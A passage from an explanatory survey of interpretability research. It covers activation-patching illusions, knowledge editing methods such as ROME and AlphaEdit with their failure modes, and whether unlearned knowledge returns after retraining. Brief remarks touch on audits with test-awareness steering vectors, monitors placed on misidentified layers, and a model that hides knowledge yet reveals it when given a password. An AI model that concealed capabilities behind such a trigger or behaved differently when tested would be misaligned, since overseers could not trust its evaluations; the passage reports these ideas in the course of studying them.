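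y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third unit alone produces the output. The first unit varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second is a dormant pathway because it could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher wants to find where the network stores its input. The researcher runs it on 1, patches in the value along some direction from a run on 5, and checks whether the output becomes 5. Patching the third unit works. Surprisingly, so does patching along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the other two:

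1. On input 5, the units are (5, 0, 5), and their dot product with v is 3.54. On input 1, they are (1, 0, 1), and the dot product is 0.71.
2. The patch adds the difference, 2.83, times v. This comes to (2, 2, 0).
3. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The first unit records that the other input was 5, and the patch uses this to switch on the second unit. Patching either unit alone leaves the output at 1. The researcher could easily conclude that the network stores its input along v, although its output normally depends on neither unit. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

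They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small when it completed a sentence with the right name. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The direction was supposed to represent which name came first. In an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, patching along the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference.

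A direction trained on the residual stream kept much more of its effect. Patching it reduced the preference by 141%, so the model preferred the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 128% after the researchers removed the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads don't read.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They apply the same check to the third unit of the tiny network, the only unit that normally contributes to the output. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only that part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction also fails the check.

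The patch gives 1.8 only if the researcher leaves that part at its reduced length. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, the patch gives the full 5, but so does the corresponding part of v. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, whichever version the researcher uses.

This doesn't settle the matter for GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 entries and the failure of the whole-MLP patch is separate evidence. Wu and colleagues interpret the MLP patch as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts may contribute to the answer, so a part is still significant if patching it consistently removes almost half of the preference. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for training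 each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may have been fitted only to produce one particular answer.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the real mechanism. Wu and colleagues compare the tiny network to the sum x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their tiny network, but not that it is artificial in GPT-2. They also found a direction that worked after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is a strong reason to doubt that a successful patch reveals something the MLP learned in training.

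If someone only wants the tiny network to output 5, it doesn't matter who is right, but it could matter later. Suppose an engineer deletes the first unit to save memory, since it has no effect on the output. The network still copies its input perfectly, and patching the third unit still works, but patching along v now does nothing.

### Activations outside their normal range

Patching along v gives the second unit a value it never has on any input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods, including patching with a difference of means and replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect the later layers, but it can switch on units that are normally inactive.

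In one of their examples, a unit is active only when h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is above 0. The activations for answer A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for answer B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is inactive on all four. The difference of means between A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now has a value of 0.5, and this alone changes the network's answer from B to A, even though the network never uses the unit when it answers A without the intervention.

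The same unit also pushes the network towards a third answer, C. After the intervention, the network answers A when a certain feature of the context is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the intervention, this input would produce C only above 1.25. A team whose test prompts all stayed below 0.75 would see a perfect success rate and miss that the intervention had lowered the threshold for C.

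Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily interventions activate such pathways. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and made sure the pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then disabled the pathways to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

Distributed alignment search often relied on the planted pathways. When the researchers trained directions to change whether a model wrote "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the successes got most of their effect from a planted pathway. For a kind of pathway that kept every unit within its normal range, however, the share was 6% to 25%. The search rewards any direction that produces the intended output, whether or not it works through the model's usual mechanism. In GPT-2, a penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut the share from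 nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

On the pronoun task, checking how far the changed activations were from ordinary ones was a misleading way to look for these cases. By two common measures of distance, the interventions that worked through planted pathways tended to be closer to ordinary activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen got better results by forcing each unit in later layers back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measuring how much of the effect disappeared.

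In models without planted pathways, this test flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions. This suggests only that those successes rarely relied on units outside their normal range. When Liu and Chen planted pathways that used unusual combinations of ordinary values, the test missed nearly all the successes that depended on them, flagging at most 2.6%. It flagged about 30% of successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers barred the search from the most obvious directions, but nobody knows whether those successes used the wrong mechanism.

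### When the wrong reason is good enough

An intervention can succeed even if the explanation behind it is false. Liu and Chen accept that unusual computation may be fine if the claim is only that an intervention controls behaviour. A company that only wants its assistant to write more formally can therefore use a well-tested steering vector, even if the vector works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

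The false explanation becomes a problem when the company relies on it for something else. For example, it might put a monitor on the layer because it believes the model represents formality there. The vector's success doesn't establish this, so the company would have to test the monitor on ordinary text without steering.

An hour-long audit may depend more on the correct mechanism than a permanent change of tone does. If one of Anthropic's vectors for awareness of testing caused misbehaviour through a pathway that Claude never uses on its own, the result would provide little evidence about how Claude behaves after release.

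### Removing a direction during training

Correct interpretation also matters a great deal for concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025. The method projects unwanted directions out of a model's activations during fine-tuning, so that training can't use them. The aim is to change how the model generalises to new inputs without changing the training data.

The toy data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor show why the labels matter. Suppose the model has one direction for "doctor" and another for "male", and both have a value of 1 whenever the right translation is masculine. Fine-tuning has to find weights that satisfy

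w₁·doctor + w₂·male = 1

If both weights start at 0, ordinary training would raise each to 0.5, and a female doctor would later get a masculine score of 0.5. If the team projects out "doctor" during training, all the weight goes to "male", and a female doctor correctly scores 0. But if the team has confused the two labels and projects out "male", she scores 1, a worse bias than if the team had done nothing.

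The model fits the training data perfectly in all three cases, so the team can't detect the mistake from that data. Projecting out random directions is a useful control for whether the choice of direction matters, but it wouldn't reveal that the team had swapped the labels. A few test sentences about female doctors would reveal the swap and show whether the model had learned the bias through another direction that the team didn't remove.

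The team would also have to check for side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* points out that earlier work recommended adding persona vectors during training because this preserved the model's abilities, but hadn't measured whether the model still refused harmful requests. Removing directions during training needs the same check, because a direction labelled "doctor" might also help the model recognise dangerous medical questions.

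## Editing facts away from where they appear to be stored

Knowledge editing also tends to start with trying to locate a fact in the model, since an editor has to choose which of the model's billions of weights to change. ROME, the best-known method, grew out of an attempt to find where a model stores its facts. It works well on single facts, but later experiments found that its success depends little on where those facts appear to be stored.

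### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Causal tracing compares a clean run on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", a corrupted run in which noise hides the subject, and a restored run that keeps the noise but puts back one activation from the clean run. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express the result as a share of the probability that the noise removed:

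tracing effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

where p is the probability of the right answer in each run. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation brought it back to 0.462, the tracing effect there would be 0.5.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and applied it to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP's output at that token recovered up to 6.6, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the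 model processes the end of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

They built ROME to test this. An MLP contains two matrices. The first helps turn the MLP's input into a long list of numbers k, called the key, and the second, W, turns the key into the MLP's output v = Wk, called the value. On this view, the key identifies the Space Needle and the value contains what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME goes through three steps:

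1. It records the key at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 random openings to the sentence. This is k*.
2. It searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that k* produces v*, while disturbing the other keys as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

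The matrix C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. (In practice, ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text.)

Suppose keys and values have only two entries, and the value (1, 0) means Seattle and (0, 1) means Paris. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), a Seattle market has (1, 1) and a Seattle aquarium has (1, −1). The matrix W turns any key (a, b) into (a, 0), so all three get the value for Seattle. For these keys, C has 3 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so C⁻¹k* is (1/3, 0) and Λ is (−3, 3). The edited matrix turns (a, b) into (0, a). The Space Needle now gets the value for Paris, but so do the market and the aquarium, because their keys overlap with the Space Needle's. Real keys have thousands of entries, so two subjects usually overlap much less.

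In tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one for practically every fact, and for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. The model still preferred the right answer for 75.4% of similar subjects, down only slightly from 78.1% before the edits. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that Curie collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister, but it did not change the field it gave for the physicist Robert Millikan.

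Edits also generalised best in the middle layers, where the average tracing effect was high. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. The natural next step is to trace each fact and then edit the layer where its tracing effect is largest. The 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues still arranges the field's methods in much the same order, with localisation before intervention.

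### Tracing effects and successful edits

Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing an individual fact helps choose which layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited each one separately at nine layers, and compared the success of each edit with the fact's tracing effect at that layer. They scored each edit by the fraction it achieved of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. For example, an edit that raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.91 would score 0.81/0.9, or 0.9.

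Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but this made almost no difference to whether edits succeeded. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

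Those two percentages partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer's poor results. Success on paraphrased prompts varied more, but the layer still accounted for 27.9% of that variation and the tracing effect added only 2.4 points, so the ceiling alone doesn't explain the result.

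Hase and colleagues wondered whether tracing would be more useful for a task more like tracing itself. They tried four variants of the usual task and four editing methods, including MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers. For a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, the tasks were:

| Task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added to the variation explained |
|---|---|---|
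| Error injection (the usual task) | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer from the corrupted run | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing uses the same noisy input as tracing, which is probably why tracing helped most there. Even so, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer. The result for erasure is more surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored should help someone remove it.

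Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits how the residual stream works, with every layer adding to a running total, and Meng and colleagues had already guessed that any middle layer could hold any fact. Another possible explanation is that a fact is spread over so many layers that an edit anywhere hits part of it, but the results were the same for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The finding is still puzzling, because rearranging a model's layers usually damages it badly.

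Causal tracing may also correctly identify where information about the subject passes through the model, but that need not be the best place to change the information. It also led Meng and colleagues to edit at the last token of the subject, which works better than editing at other tokens. The evidence covers short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so it doesn't rule out a localisation method that predicts edit success in a larger model.

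These results make an unstable localisation less of a problem for the team with the dose edit. If two analyses place the old dose in different layers, the team can try the edit at both and keep the one that does better in tests. The tests have to cover the model's other knowledge of the subject as well as the new answer. Hase and colleagues found that editing later layers generally did less damage to that other knowledge, although editing earlier layers was better for changing the answer.

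### Edits at randomly chosen places

If an edit can succeed away from where a fact seems to be stored, its success at the expected place is weak evidence that the fact is stored there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The paper followed an earlier method that trains a probe on every head, picks the 16 heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and steers the model at those heads.

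Steering at the 16 chosen heads made the model's answers more truthful, while steering at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This seemed to support the localisation, but the steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe would probably also get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training a vector, and a rule for how strongly to add it on each input, to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely.

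With these trained edits, the 16 chosen heads and many of the random sets did about as well as fine-tuning without any restriction on the heads. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them were as effective, although none had an especially accurate probe. If the sample is typical, about 200 of the model's heads would work equally well, and they can't all be the one place where the model represents truthfulness.

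The training data contained thousands of pairs of true and false answers, so the trained edits may have added information instead of using what the model already had at those heads. This would explain why the location mattered so little. The probe-chosen heads did have a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they might still be related to what the model knows. The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, but one clear case is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't establish where the model stores information.

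The comparison also shows how a control can mislead. Someone who tried only the original steering method at random heads would have concluded that the chosen heads were special. A fair control needs an edit tailored as carefully to the random location as to the expected one.

A company shouldn't rely on the 16 chosen heads to monitor truthfulness either, because editing a head outside that group could make the model less truthful.

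### Facts that should change and facts that should not

Changing one fact usually requires changing others. If the maximum dose of a drug falls from 4 grams a day to 3, the maximum number of 500-milligram tablets falls from 8 to 6. An assistant that gives the new dose but still allows 8 tablets could be more dangerous than one that is consistently out of date, because the correct dose makes the whole answer look reliable.

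Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark for such consequences. For an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, they check whether:

- Prince also becomes the sibling's sibling
- the model can name the profession of Prince's sibling
- it can name the siblings of the founder of Prince's record label
- the edit holds under Prince's full name
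- Prince's existing sister is still a sister
- Prince's mother stays the same

The scores include only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, yet editing methods still averaged only 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the kind of fact. The edits nearly always carried over to other names for the subject, but rarely to more complicated consequences. When ROME edited facts about popular subjects in GPT-J, the model drew the right logical conclusions only 5.5% of the time. *ChainEdit* (2025), which presents a later method for spreading edits to related facts, still describes this kind of conclusion as the hardest category.

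Edits also changed facts that should have stayed the same. In GPT-2 XL, only 37.6% of the unrelated facts about an edited subject survived a ROME edit. In a sample of 200 failures on related facts after ROME edits to the first LLaMA model, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5%. It avoided answering in 45% and wrote something wrong or irrelevant in 34.5%.

The damage can extend to other subjects. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used the editing method ROME to make a small GPT-2 model place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also gave Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace. The standard test had missed this because its prompts about other subjects never mention the edited one. The researchers put the edited fact before each prompt and measured how often the model still preferred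 the right answer.

| GPT-J | Standard prompts | Edited fact mentioned first |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83% | 63% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 79% | 54% |

The unedited model also gets worse, because a misleading sentence now comes before the question, but ROME falls further behind it, from 4 points to 30. Fine-tuning looks better here, although its edits carry over less well to paraphrases. Conversations about a drug mention its name repeatedly, so the team with the dose edit would need prompts in which the drug appears before a question about a different one.

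### Letting the edited model finish its answer

Even the high success rates for the edited fact itself depended on lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct three models' wrong answers, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. On their new benchmark of everyday questions, the usual tests gave an average success rate of about 96%. When the edited Llama-2-7b-chat had to answer normally, the rate was 38.5%.

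Much of the gap comes from a shortcut called teacher forcing. Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola", the husband of the photographer Grete Stern. The usual test of the second name gives the model "Horacio", whether or not the model would have written it. A model that would have started with the wrong name can therefore get credit for "Coppola". In ordinary use, the wrong first name stays in place, and the model bases the rest of its answer on it.

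The usual tests also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. If the correct answer is "3 grams a day", an assistant that writes "3 grams a day, or 4 if the pain is severe" would pass, because the test keeps only the first four words. GRACE and WISE, two methods that attach extra memory to a model, often gave the right answer and then continued with something false. GRACE was also sensitive to the wording around the question. When Yang and colleagues added instructions before the question but kept the lenient parts of the test, its score on Llama-3-8b fell from 99.8% to 41.2%.

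The methods differed widely despite the low average. On the same benchmark, ROME corrected Llama-3-8b's answers to 69% of the questions, while GRACE corrected 2%. Both had scored about 99% on the old tests, so those tests were nearly useless for choosing between them.

Yang and colleagues also tested sequential edits to the same model, and after 1,000 edits the average success rate was about 10%. A company that updates its model whenever a guideline changes would eventually face this problem, even if each edit worked perfectly on its own.

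### Protecting facts without locating them

One way to limit the damage is to restrict what an edit can change. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does this without a better explanation of how the model stores facts. It collects in a matrix K₀ the keys for a sample of knowledge that should stay the same, usually 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. It then allows only changes that have no effect on those keys.

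If Δ is the change that an editor would like to make, AlphaEdit multiplies it by a projection matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0. The edited matrix then gives the same output as before for every protected key:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

The directions that no protected key uses make up the null space, which gives the method its full name, null-space constrained editing. Within that space, AlphaEdit looks for the Δ that minimises

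‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term measures the error on the new facts, whose keys are K₁ and whose values are V₁. The second keeps the change small, and the third discourages changes to facts from earlier edits, whose keys are Kₚ.

In the example with the Seattle landmarks, suppose the team protects the market, whose key is (1, 1). The only direction left to edit is (1, −1). Ignoring the penalty on size, the edited matrix turns (a, b) into (b, a − b). The Space Needle, (1, 0), becomes (0, 1), which is Paris, and the market becomes (1, 0), which is still Seattle. The unprotected aquarium, whose key is (1, −1), becomes (−1, 2), which points to Paris more strongly than the Space Needle's value. If the team also protects the aquarium, the two protected keys cover the whole plane, and no edit is possible.

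The same conflict arises in a real model. The keys for 100,000 sampled facts use almost every direction at least slightly, so a strict version of AlphaEdit would leave hardly any room for edits. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if the protected keys use it only slightly (an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ below 0.01), which means that even the sampled facts are protected only approximately.

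In 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, made in batches of 100, AlphaEdit made the new answer more likely than the old one 98.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. It also preserved the model's scores on six general language tasks after 3,000 edits. But the share of similar subjects for which the model preferred the right answer fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. MEMIT did worse, at 51.6%, but AlphaEdit's drop of more than 20 points shows that its mathematical guarantee falls well short of ensuring that nothing else changes.

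The guarantee does not cover facts outside the sample, whose keys the edit may affect. The edit may also affect a sampled fact's key when someone asks about the fact in another language or after a long conversation. Earlier edits are not guaranteed to survive either, because AlphaEdit only penalizes interference with them. The sample consists of encyclopedia facts, so it doesn't directly protect behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. AlphaEdit also does nothing to update the number of tablets when the dose changes. A team can add the knowledge it cares about most to the sample, but it has to think of that knowledge first, and each addition leaves less room for edits.

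### Thousands of edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the main results at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table shows the percentage of edited facts for which the new answer was more likely than the old one.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
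| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Since this test compares only two answers, a model that had lost all useful information would score about 50%. All four models were near that level at 5,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan suggest that AlphaEdit may run out of unused directions at that point. GPT-J's recovery is hard to reconcile with this explanation, since another 5,000 edits are unlikely to repair a ruined model. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. If the evaluation is at fault, the error could just as well be in the results at 5,000 edits.

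The tests of general abilities give clearer evidence of damage. In Llama 3 8B, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits. The score on a set of yes/no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. On a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous, its score held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply.

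Much earlier, after 2,000 edits, the models' written answers were already often incoherent, although their scores on the probability tests were almost perfect. Suresh and Hariharan found a probable bug in the code that generates text, but fixing it helped only the unedited models. They couldn't determine whether the edits or the remaining code caused the incoherence. In either case, a team that relied on the probability scores would have missed it.

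AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's design. Its success rate was 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45% on Gemma 2 2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra step in Gemma that rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the edit no longer adds what AlphaEdit is designed to add.

Other research from 2026 has increased the number of edits a model can take, again mostly by limiting changes to the weights. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that general abilities depend heavily on the dominant directions of each weight matrix, along which it has its strongest effects, and that repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions. Protecting them helped preserve abilities through as many as 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) compared methods that stay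 stable over long sequences of edits and found that they share a normalisation step, which limits the size of the updates and makes them increasingly independent of one another. Removing this step made performance collapse immediately.

These methods address how the damage from edits adds up, and a team can use them without settling where any particular fact is stored. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, instead build a circuit for each piece of knowledge and edit only a few parts of it. They report that models kept their scores on MMLU and on a set of maths problems after 3,000 edits, while other methods caused progressive damage. This is some evidence that a more detailed explanation can help. But changing fewer parts might reduce the damage wherever those parts are, so a fair test would compare edits guided by the circuit with equally small, well-made edits at random places.

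The number of edits to a single subject can be a limit, as well as the total number of edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) studied several edits to the same subject, such as changes to a drug's dose, side effects and interactions. The paper's own method scored 67.3% on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 consecutive edits and 59.2% after 40. A team that tested thousands of edits to different drugs could still miss this problem.

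A team can avoid some of the accumulated damage by making edits together instead of one after another. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compared the two methods on 10,000 edits and found that making them together was clearly better for both the success of the edits and general language ability. A company that keeps the original weights and a list of its edits could therefore apply the whole list to a clean copy each time a guideline changes.

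The company could also put the new fact in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues did this by starting each question with "Imagine that" and the edited fact. On LLaMA, this scored an average of 29 points higher than ROME on questions about the consequences of an edit. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) develops a related approach for long series of updates, with a selector that retrieves the knowledge each question needs. Retrieval can fail when a question is worded unusually, and it doesn't help with copies of the model that other people run without it. But for an assistant on the company's own servers, an operator could correct a wrong dose by changing one line of text, without knowing which layer the old dose came from.

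## Unlearning and whether removed knowledge returns

When an operator corrects a dose in the prompt, the old dose stays in the model's weights. This does no harm as long as the assistant gives the new one. It matters much more when the aim is to remove private or dangerous knowledge, because someone may be able to recover that knowledge by retraining the model.

### What to forget and what to keep

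Researchers specify an unlearning task with two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as questions and answers about one person's address. The retain set contains examples of what it should keep. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first released in October 2025), a benchmark study, gives the usual goal as a weighted sum of two terms to minimise, the same form as the goal for knowledge editing. The first term is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and the second is low when it does well on the retain set. The terms therefore measure efficacy and specificity, but not persistence.

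Fan and colleagues sort twelve unlearning methods into three families. The first lowers the probability of the original answers. Its simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, and gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. The second family scrambles the model's activations on the forget set. Its best-known method, RMU, pushes them towards a random vector. The third trains the model to reply with something like "I don't know". Most studies test whether unlearning worked with multiple-choice questions. Fan and colleagues found that these often overstate success because they don't test what the model writes when it answers freely.

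### Hiding an answer or removing the knowledge

Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer to some question, and the model gives that answer whenever the score is above 0. Unlearning could reduce the neuron's contribution to 0, which would remove the knowledge. Or it could leave that neuron alone and train another one to contribute −6, which would only suppress the answer. The model fails the question in both cases. But if later training weakens the second neuron from −6 to −2, the score rises to 3 and the answer comes back. Tests of the model's behaviour can't distinguish the two cases. *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* also criticises behavioural tests for this weakness.

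Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this pattern in real models. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with it. A positive product means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one means that it opposes it. If unlearning removed the knowledge, support should fall. For most methods, opposition grew by much more than support fell. (These products are estimates from gradients, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen if someone ablated the neuron.)

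Yang and colleagues then retrained an unlearned 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from 0% to 68% when the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent and to 53% with RMU, but only to 18% with a method called NPO. They put random guessing at 33%, so only scores above that suggest that knowledge came back. Retraining on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the forget set never took Llama clearly above the guessing level, but it raised accuracy to 64% in a Qwen model unlearned with gradient ascent. Their own method, which penalises any growth in opposition during unlearning, left both models well below the guessing level after retraining on a tenth of the forget set.

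Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Imagine training one model in a world where the answer is 1948 and another in a world where it is 1949, then making both unlearn the date. If unlearning removed the information, nobody could tell from the final weights which world a model came from. In symbols,

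I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that a person couldn't work out from general knowledge. Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so researchers need an indirect test.

### Relearning tests

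A relearning test trains the model further and checks whether the lost knowledge returns. Earlier tests often retrained the model on the same facts it had unlearned and counted the training steps until it could state them again. The count is hard to interpret because a model can also learn a fact from scratch.

Deeb and Roger avoid this by using facts that can't be inferred from each other, such as the years of unrelated events. They make the model unlearn all of the facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. The retraining can't teach the model the held-out facts, so if it gets them right, the information must have stayed in the weights through unlearning.

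They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with three sets of facts from the model's original training. They divided the model's accuracy after unlearning and retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. The rate includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would still score 25%, a recovery rate of 42%. In that case, a recovery rate of 88% would still mean that 79% of the accuracy above chance had come back. The facts were often recoverable even when the unlearning was strong enough to badly damage the rest of the model.

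Deeb and Roger also checked whether the test could detect knowledge that was certainly still in a model. They trained invented birthdays into the first half of the model's layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the weights. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the birthdays from about 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%, so the test can detect such hidden knowledge.

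A test that recovers nothing is weaker evidence. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The discussion under Roger (2024), *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, raises the more troubling possibility that a model could strongly resist fine-tuning but still produce the hidden knowledge when given a password. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't easily show whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

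The results were different for facts that researchers had added by fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birthdays without restricting the layers, recovery rates were below 35% for both gradient difference and training on wrong answers, not far from chance. The rate for RMU was still high. The first version of this experiment seemed to show that the birthdays could be recovered, but a reviewer's comment led them to find that the data gave some names several birthdays. In a correction, Roger warns that experiments on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. This is a problem for research on where models store facts, because researchers can be surest of a fact's location when they have put it there themselves.

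How well unlearning lasts also depends on the kind of later training. Fan and colleagues found that methods that lower the probability of answers generally hold up better when someone retrains the model on part of the forget set, while methods that scramble activations hold up better against fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. A team that reports only one kind of relearning test could easily choose the wrong method for its situation.

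### Whether the location matters

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing barely helps to predict where an edit will succeed. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that this is a fault of one type of localisation. They share Meng and colleagues' account, in which MLPs look up a fact, such as an athlete's sport, and later components extract it for the answer. Methods such as causal tracing select the parts of the model with the largest effect on the output, which favours the extraction stage. Guo and colleagues expected that editing this stage would leave the sport in the residual stream, so a different prompt format or some retraining could still recover it.

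To find the lookup stage, the researchers trained probes to read the sport after each layer and chose the MLP layers where accuracy climbed steeply. They then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the parts chosen by the lookup method, by causal tracing or at random. The number of trainable weights was the same in each case. They then retrained each model on the right sports for half of these athletes and tested it on the other half. As much as 63% of the lost information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over far better to multiple-choice questions.

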